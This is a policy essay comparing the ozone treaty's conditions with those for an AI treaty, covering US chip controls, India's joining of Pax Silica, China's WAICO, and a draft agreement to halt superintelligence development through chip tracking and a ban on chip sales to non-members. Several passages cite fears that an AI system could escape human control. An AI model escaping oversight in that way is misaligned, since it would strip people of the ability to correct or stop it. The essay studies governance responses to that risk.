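India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, about ten weeks after its launch. S. Krishnan, the senior official in the electronics and IT ministry, signed for India at an AI summit in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that observers had half expected India to join, but not so soon.

India's foreign ministry called India's signing of the Pax Silica Declaration, and a joint statement on AI with the United States, a milestone in relations between the two countries. It said this reaffirmed a shared commitment to resilient supply chains, critical minerals and "trusted compute" (News On AIR, *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone*, 2026). The ministry also said that nations "committed to freedom, partnership, and long-term resilience" would build the future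 of AI (Arab News, *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI*).

The phrase "trusted compute" is about as close as these statements come to addressing access to chips. It implies that only some suppliers and users of computing power are trustworthy, and India expected to be among them. The statements contain no demand for a right to buy chips, request for technology on special terms, or objection to the controls on China.

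India's position has improved a good deal since January 2025. The Diffusion Rule, which would have capped its imports of computing power, is gone. The November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, and India is not one of them. An Indian data centre that rents many chips to Chinese companies could still fall under the worldwide control, but this affects one line of business, not India's own use of AI.

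In 2025 and 2026 the United States shifted its controls away from India and towards China, and offered India a place in the group discussing them. India's government has therefore had little to protest about, and its response does not show that it has come to accept American technology controls in principle. Its reaction if Washington brought back a worldwide cap would be a much better test.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

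No treaty restricts trade in AI chips, so China cannot end the American controls by joining one, and neither can Singapore, Malaysia or the other countries in the November rule. The controls are national measures, and the US government decides when they end.

Trump and Xi gave little sign that this would soon change when they met in Shenzhen the week the chip rule took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi also called for cooperation on safety.

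Xi's appeal required little of China, since he could expect Trump to refuse, and a general call for human control commits nobody to inspections or limits. Still, the two countries' positions are awkward for anyone who hopes to turn the chip controls into the trade clause of an AI treaty. The United States, which has the most power to withhold chips, does not want global rules, while China, the target of the controls, says it wants to cooperate.

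### A draft treaty with a ban on sales to non-members

Researchers outside government have drafted the kind of treaty that is missing. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be built safely.

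The table sets out the clauses that matter most to a state outside the coalition.

| Subject | What members would accept | Effect on a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and monitoring of those above 10²² | No duty to comply, but members could treat a large run as a threat |
| Existing chips | Larger groups of AI chips allowed only at sites that inspectors monitor | No inspections, and so no way to reassure members |
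| Sales of AI chips | Sales to other members only | No new chips from any member |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force | Members could use these against it too |

The limits on training would bar all members, including the United States and China, from building new models as large as the leading ones of 2023, which companies had trained with well over 10²⁴ calculations. Members could keep using the AI systems they already had.

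Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. A training run of this size needs a large number of advanced chips for weeks or months, and the cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. If members know where the chips are and what they are being used for, they can be fairly confident that nobody is breaking the limit. Each chip that leaves the coalition makes members less confident. The ban on sales to non-members is therefore part of verification as well as a penalty for staying out.

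In this respect the clause has a more direct purpose than the ozone treaty's ban. A refrigerator sold to a non-member in 1990 did some damage, but it did not help the buyer undo the whole treaty. The draft AI agreement would also let members use force, on the grounds that a single successful project anywhere could be catastrophic. The Montreal Protocol contains no such power, and a government that already suspected the coalition's motives would probably find the power to use force more alarming than the ban on sales.

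In Scott Barrett's model, how much a state loses by staying out of a treaty depends on how many others have joined, but with AI chips it matters more which states join. If the United States, its chipmaking partners and China all joined, then from the first day an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips. If China stayed out, it could become the main supplier to the other outsiders, and the threat of being cut off would be much weaker.

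The draft would therefore reverse China's current role, making it one of the two leading members and having it help enforce the ban. Other states with AI ambitions, such as India, would come under pressure to join. India would face a choice much like the one it faced over CFCs in 1989.

A country could buy advanced chips as a member of such a treaty, withdraw, and then use them for the training that the treaty forbids. This problem was much smaller with CFCs, because a former member's stock would gradually run out. A large stock of chips would stay useful for years, and a government might need only months to train a dangerous model. An AI treaty would therefore need to settle what happens to a member's chips before that member leaves, but a state that had to hand them over might reasonably doubt that it had ever been free to withdraw.

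Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They warn that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective, for example if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computation. Inspectors would then have to track smaller groups of chips, and members would have to refuse to supply non-members with goods that are closer to ordinary computers.

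## Which of the ozone conditions are missing for AI

Eight features of the ozone treaty could explain why China and India complained about its terms but joined anyway. As of December 2026, three of them are partly in place for AI and the other five are missing. Some are best compared with the existing American chip controls, and others with a treaty that no government has yet proposed. They also differ in importance. The weapons cases of the 1990s suggest that both governments cared more about being able to end a restriction by joining on acceptable terms than about payment.

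### The advantage from having more AI chips

A country gained almost no power over others by using more CFCs. In 1986 the United States used about eight times as much of the listed chemicals as China, and China is not known to have described that gap as a threat.

The gap in AI computing power is about the same size, but both governments care a great deal about it. Dan Wang's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026) puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's and the lead of American AI companies at six to nine months. A United Nations science panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution, 2026).

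The gap in computing power is wider between the two countries' largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a data centre in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Horinger probably has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power, and Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

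American officials have to consider whether selling AI chips to China would weaken the United States, a question no official faced over refrigerants. China will not match American computing power soon with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap between the two countries is smaller because Chinese companies also use foreign chips, which is why sales and rentals matter so much to Washington. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and such sales could erode the American lead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the chip controls are really about who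 builds advanced AI.

China has an advantage of its own in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help such models spread. Each government can therefore see the other's AI exports as extending that country's influence. The first ozone condition, that the banned good should bring little military or economic advantage, is missing for AI.

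### Restraint by the sponsors

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and under the treaty rich countries had to start cutting ten years before poor ones. With AI, the United States has restricted China's access to chips while American companies build ever larger data centres.

America's domestic AI rules are mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but rules out compulsory licensing. The European Union has delayed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. China issued as many national AI safety standards in the first six months of 2025 as in the previous three years, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize-winning student essay. But standards govern how companies build AI, and neither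 China nor the United States is known to have capped the size of the models companies may train.

The US government did hold up the release of one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in 2026. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants said that many members of the US-led group Pax Silica now wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models. These partners saw American restraint as a risk to their supply.

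This condition is absent too, though a treaty could supply it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban very large training runs for every member. The ban would affect the United States and China first because they do most of that training. The draft lists the loss of America's lead among the treaty's drawbacks. That loss would make the treaty easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

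### Why a delay is harder to grant

The ozone treaty could give developing countries ten more years because they used so little and each ton did a fixed amount of damage. At 7,000 tons a year, India would have used 70,000 tons in that time, about as much as the countries on the OECD's list used in three weeks of 1986. At its 1986 rate, China would have used as much in ten years as those countries did in about five months. Both countries' use grew, but members could estimate the damage from each extra ton, and the cuts that followed would limit it.

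Scher and colleagues fear that a single AI system could permanently escape human control. If they are right, the harm would not build up gradually, as ozone damage does. A country that built such a system in the ninth year of a ten-year delay would do all of the harm at once, however little computing power it had used until then.

A delay would also weaken the limits on everyone else. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that better methods cut the calculations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this trend, if it continued, would affect their draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and its rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

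| Years from now | Calculations needed to match a run of 10²⁴ today | H100s needed to match 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003 |

*Calculated from a constant threefold fall each year.*

After a little over four years, a developer could match today's largest permitted run with fewer than 10²² calculations, and so wouldn't need approval. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research as well as training. But a country with a ten-year delay could keep doing the research, and once it published a better method, developers everywhere could use it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary calculations about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress.

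China's position makes a delay even harder. If American companies stopped training larger models and Chinese companies had another year to continue, the American lead of six to nine months would disappear within that year, and China would be ahead in a technology that both governments consider vital. Ten extra years of CFCs let India keep using plants that it would eventually have to close, but gave it no comparable advantage.

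Several officials and researchers think the coming months matter a great deal. The UN panel reported that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase in a year. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, as saying on 30 November 2026 that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued the work its AI research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

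All of this assumes the treaty aims to prevent loss of control. If it instead dealt with fraud, or with chatbots that harm their users' mental health, the damage would grow with use, much as it did with CFCs. Countries that used little AI could wait a long time before complying, with little harm to anyone else.

Even a treaty about loss of control could delay some duties, such as paying contributions. A short delay in applying training restrictions might also be safe for countries well behind the leaders. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. But members would have to limit how many chips such a country could buy in the meantime, much more tightly than the Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person, which hardly constrained India. No existing AI agreement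 or control gives latecomers such a delay.

### Money for poorer countries

The Multilateral Fund paid developing countries to give up CFCs. Some money is available for AI, but for other purposes. In July 2026 the US State Department invited bids for three projects under Pax Silica, meant to help track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting at Panama's ports. Each project is worth between $1 million and $50 million. That is at most $150 million in total, less than the ozone fund's first three-year budget even before adjusting for inflation. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought the sums small for the group's ambitions, though they expected more to follow.

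China offers help in other forms, none of which pays a country to give something up. In July its government published a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security, and its companies give away open-weight models. Participants in the same meeting suggested that these models had done more for other countries' AI capacity than China's diplomatic promises.

Poorer countries would probably ask for such payments if a treaty limited what they could build. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions on what the meeting should do. Governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. India had similar priorities in 1989, when it asked for technology and money before it would accept limits on CFCs.

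The cost of compliance would be hard to calculate. An engineer could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody knows what a country would earn from a model it never trains. The amounts could be very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of that one site at $6.4 billion, four times the $1.58 billion that the ozone fund had approved for China by the end of 2025. The loss would be much less than the site's cost, because the draft treaty would let the owner keep running existing models there under inspection.

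Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This might suit a country with few chips better than cash. The condition is at best partly present for AI, because governments have begun to pay for AI capacity abroad but not for restraint.

### Who gets a vote

Under the London rules of 1990, further cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals needed separate majorities of developing and developed members. The nearest equivalent for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

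WAICO's voting rules are fairly equal. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its council must try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided two thirds of all members attend. If all 29 signatories ratify the agreement, as few as 20 could hold a meeting and 14 of them could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is slightly less than two thirds of 20.) He mentions no veto for China. Any state may apply to join, but the council has to approve it, whereas nobody could refuse a state that wanted to join the ozone treaty.

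WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and no Western country has signed. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought it was more for show than for making clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had taken part, but AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African signatories.

The WAICO agreement will take effect once three countries ratify it. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was much higher because no government wanted to bear the cost of cuts almost alone. WAICO can start with three countries because membership commits them to little beyond an annual contribution. For the same reason, a vote in WAICO gives a country less influence than a vote under the Montreal Protocol, where a decision could bind the largest users of CFCs. A small country's vote in WAICO has no effect on what American companies train or who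 may buy their chips.

The first session of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, was open to all 193 member states. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The draft treaty would have binding rules, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council, because Scher and colleagues think a small group could act faster. India complained in 1989 that the largest users of CFCs could block any proposal, and it would have at least as much reason to complain about a council of two. The condition of an equal vote is therefore only partly met for AI, because the bodies that offer one cannot restrict the countries with the most AI.

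### A safe substitute

In 1986 DuPont said it could sell substitutes for CFCs within about five years. Governments could then expect that people would still have refrigerators, and chemical companies could expect to profit from the switch.

AI has no such substitute in sight. It would have to be as capable as the most advanced models but reliably under human control. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". In the letter, which Faisal quotes, they added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

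The draft treaty would leave existing models and specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, available. These could meet many ordinary needs, as the first replacements for CFCs did. But a government that wants better AI than its rival's will not accept an older model as a substitute. AI companies also have less to gain from restrictions than DuPont had, because they have no replacement to sell.

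The substitutes arriving in AI are Huawei's chips and China's open-weight models, which make it easier for a country to do without American technology. In Barrett's terms, CFC substitutes gave countries more reason to join by lowering the cost of compliance, *C*. Chinese chips and models instead lower the cost of exclusion, *E*, so countries have less to fear from staying out. Open-weight models pose an extra problem because, unlike a barrel of CFCs, they don't run out, and people can copy them without limit.

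### What scientists agree on

India joined the ozone treaty even though its own scientists had complained of "many missing links" in the evidence as late as 1988, so complete scientific agreement was not necessary. But by late 1989 the evidence was strong enough that other developing countries would not support India's request to be exempt from all limits.

Governments now also have a scientific body for AI. The UN panel has 40 members from all regions of the world. In its first report, presented in July 2026, it found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents are lagging behind the agents' abilities, and that clear evidence of a danger may come too late for governments to act. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The ozone treaty's experts did give policy advice. In 1993, for example, they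 told members that a ban on goods made with CFCs was not worth the cost of enforcing.

Experts disagree far more about the worst dangers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is large, but most respondents did not put the chance that high.

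AI also lacks a measure as good as the one used for CFCs, which chemists could count in tons and weight by the damage they do to the ozone layer. The draft treaty limits the number of calculations because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A government that doubted its rivals' motives could fairly ask why the limit was 10²⁴ and not ten times higher or lower.

Chinese and Western experts agree more about AI's risks than their countries' politics suggests. Participants in the Brookings meeting said that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories of risk as the international safety reports. They disagreed about whether China's leaders would take the risk of a catastrophe seriously before someone had built AI that could match people at most tasks. Some thought that recent American models and policies had already begun to change minds in China. The condition is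 therefore partly met, but agreement is stronger on the harms people can already see than on the catastrophe that would justify a trade ban.

### An exemption for outsiders who comply

The ozone treaty let members keep trading with a non-member that followed its rules, and in 1992 members used a similar exemption for Colombia. The American chip controls include no equivalent exemption for China.

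The United States does make exceptions for countries that support it. MITSMR Middle East reports that it relaxed its chip controls for the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the Iran conflict. China could hardly earn an exception that way, whatever safety rules it adopted, so the condition is absent. Judging by the weapons cases, its absence probably matters more than the lack of money.

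An AI treaty could include an exemption that let a country keep buying chips without joining, provided it allowed inspectors to count its chips and check their use. Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips, endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement. It might need the exemption because it could hardly join a treaty as a state if China were one of the two leading members.

### If China were a founder

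The comparison so far has mostly treated China as an outsider, as it was when governments wrote the ozone treaty. If China helped to found an AI treaty, as the draft proposes, it could hardly call the trade ban containment, because it would help set the limits and American companies would have to follow the same ones.

The problem would then move to other countries, most clearly India. In 1989 and 1990 India could bargain alongside China. If China sat on the council, India would lose its strongest partner and face two countries with about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips.

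Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join such a coalition, some reluctantly, and think sanctions could persuade others. That prediction is reasonable in Barrett's model, because states would lose so much by being excluded. But India's refusal to join the nuclear treaty, despite the suppliers' controls, suggests that some states would still refuse.

Many countries can now deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), signed the WAICO agreement in July. India joined Pax Silica but stayed out of WAICO. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) says this choice could leave India isolated. A treaty under joint American and Chinese leadership would end this freedom to choose. India might accept that in return for a guaranteed supply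 of computing power for permitted uses and a seat on the council, which the draft would allow to expand. Without them, India could make the same charge against both powers that China now makes against the United States.

### Whether danger could outweigh rivalry

The China Focus essay argues that the United States and China could find AI easier to agree on than trade, because an AI catastrophe would hurt both countries. It also notes that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work on the most advanced models, so their governments could still reach all of them. Its main precedent is a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

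That statement was easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted to leave the decision to AI. The essay's own proposals are also modest. They include a channel for reporting accidents, shared tests for dangerous abilities, and limits on AI that improves itself without human approval, helps design weapons of mass destruction, or carries out cyberattacks on its own. None of these would stop ordinary AI development or require a ban on chip sales. The essay adds that economic pressure works only when the demand is small enough for the target to accept, which counts against using a trade ban to make China give up advanced AI.

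This reply has some historical support. China joined the ozone treaty while it was under Western sanctions, and both China and India later gave up chemical weapons, although neither country's economic plans depended on those weapons. The ozone negotiations also became easier after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. A serious AI accident could make AI negotiations easier too, but people who fear that the first such accident might be irreversible cannot count on that.

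Britain is trying to get an agreement before that happens. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Its core principle is that people must always keep control of AI, according to the British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, none of which would restrict trade.

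The compact would be closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985 than to the Montreal Protocol. The Convention had governments share ozone research but set no limits. The Protocol followed two and a half years later, so a weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. But if the computing power needed for a given model fell threefold each year, it would fall about fifteenfold in that time.

### What negotiators could still add

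Some conditions were missing from the ozone treaty at first too. The table shows which of them negotiators could plausibly supply for AI.

| Condition | In the 1987 ozone treaty? | For AI in December 2026 | Could negotiators supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little advantage in the banned good | Yes | Absent | No |
| Sponsors cut first | Yes | Absent | Yes, if the United States and China agree |
| Delay for latecomers | Yes, ten years | Absent | A short one, or for minor duties |
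| Payment of costs | No, added in 1990 | Partly present | Yes, though the costs are hard to measure |
| Equal vote | No, added in 1990 | Partly present | Yes, if the leading powers share control |
| Substitutes on the way | Yes | Absent | No, this depends on research |
| Agreed science on a shared harm | Largely | Partly present | In part, through joint research |
| Exemption for outsiders who comply | Yes, on terms that suited developing countries badly | Absent | Yes, with inspections |

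Governments can also change their positions quickly. In the ozone talks, the United States rejected a separate fund in May 1990 and accepted it about five weeks later. Donald Trump's opposition to global AI rules in November 2026 therefore does not settle what the United States will accept in a year or two.

Rich countries changed the terms of the Montreal Protocol because they needed China and India to join. China has similar bargaining power over AI, since no limit on the most advanced models would last long unless China joined. Most developing countries have much less bargaining power, because they have few advanced chips and would find it hard to get more if the United States and China both refused to supply them. The United States and China could therefore make a treaty work for some time without offering everyone else good terms.

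Negotiators would also have less time. India joined the Montreal Protocol nearly five years after it was concluded, and the delay did the treaty little harm. If the computing power needed for a given model fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 180 over the same period. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures to build trust and transparency, then adding the limits in stages. Governments could agree to those first steps sooner, but companies would keep installing chips in the meantime, and inspectors would later have to find them.
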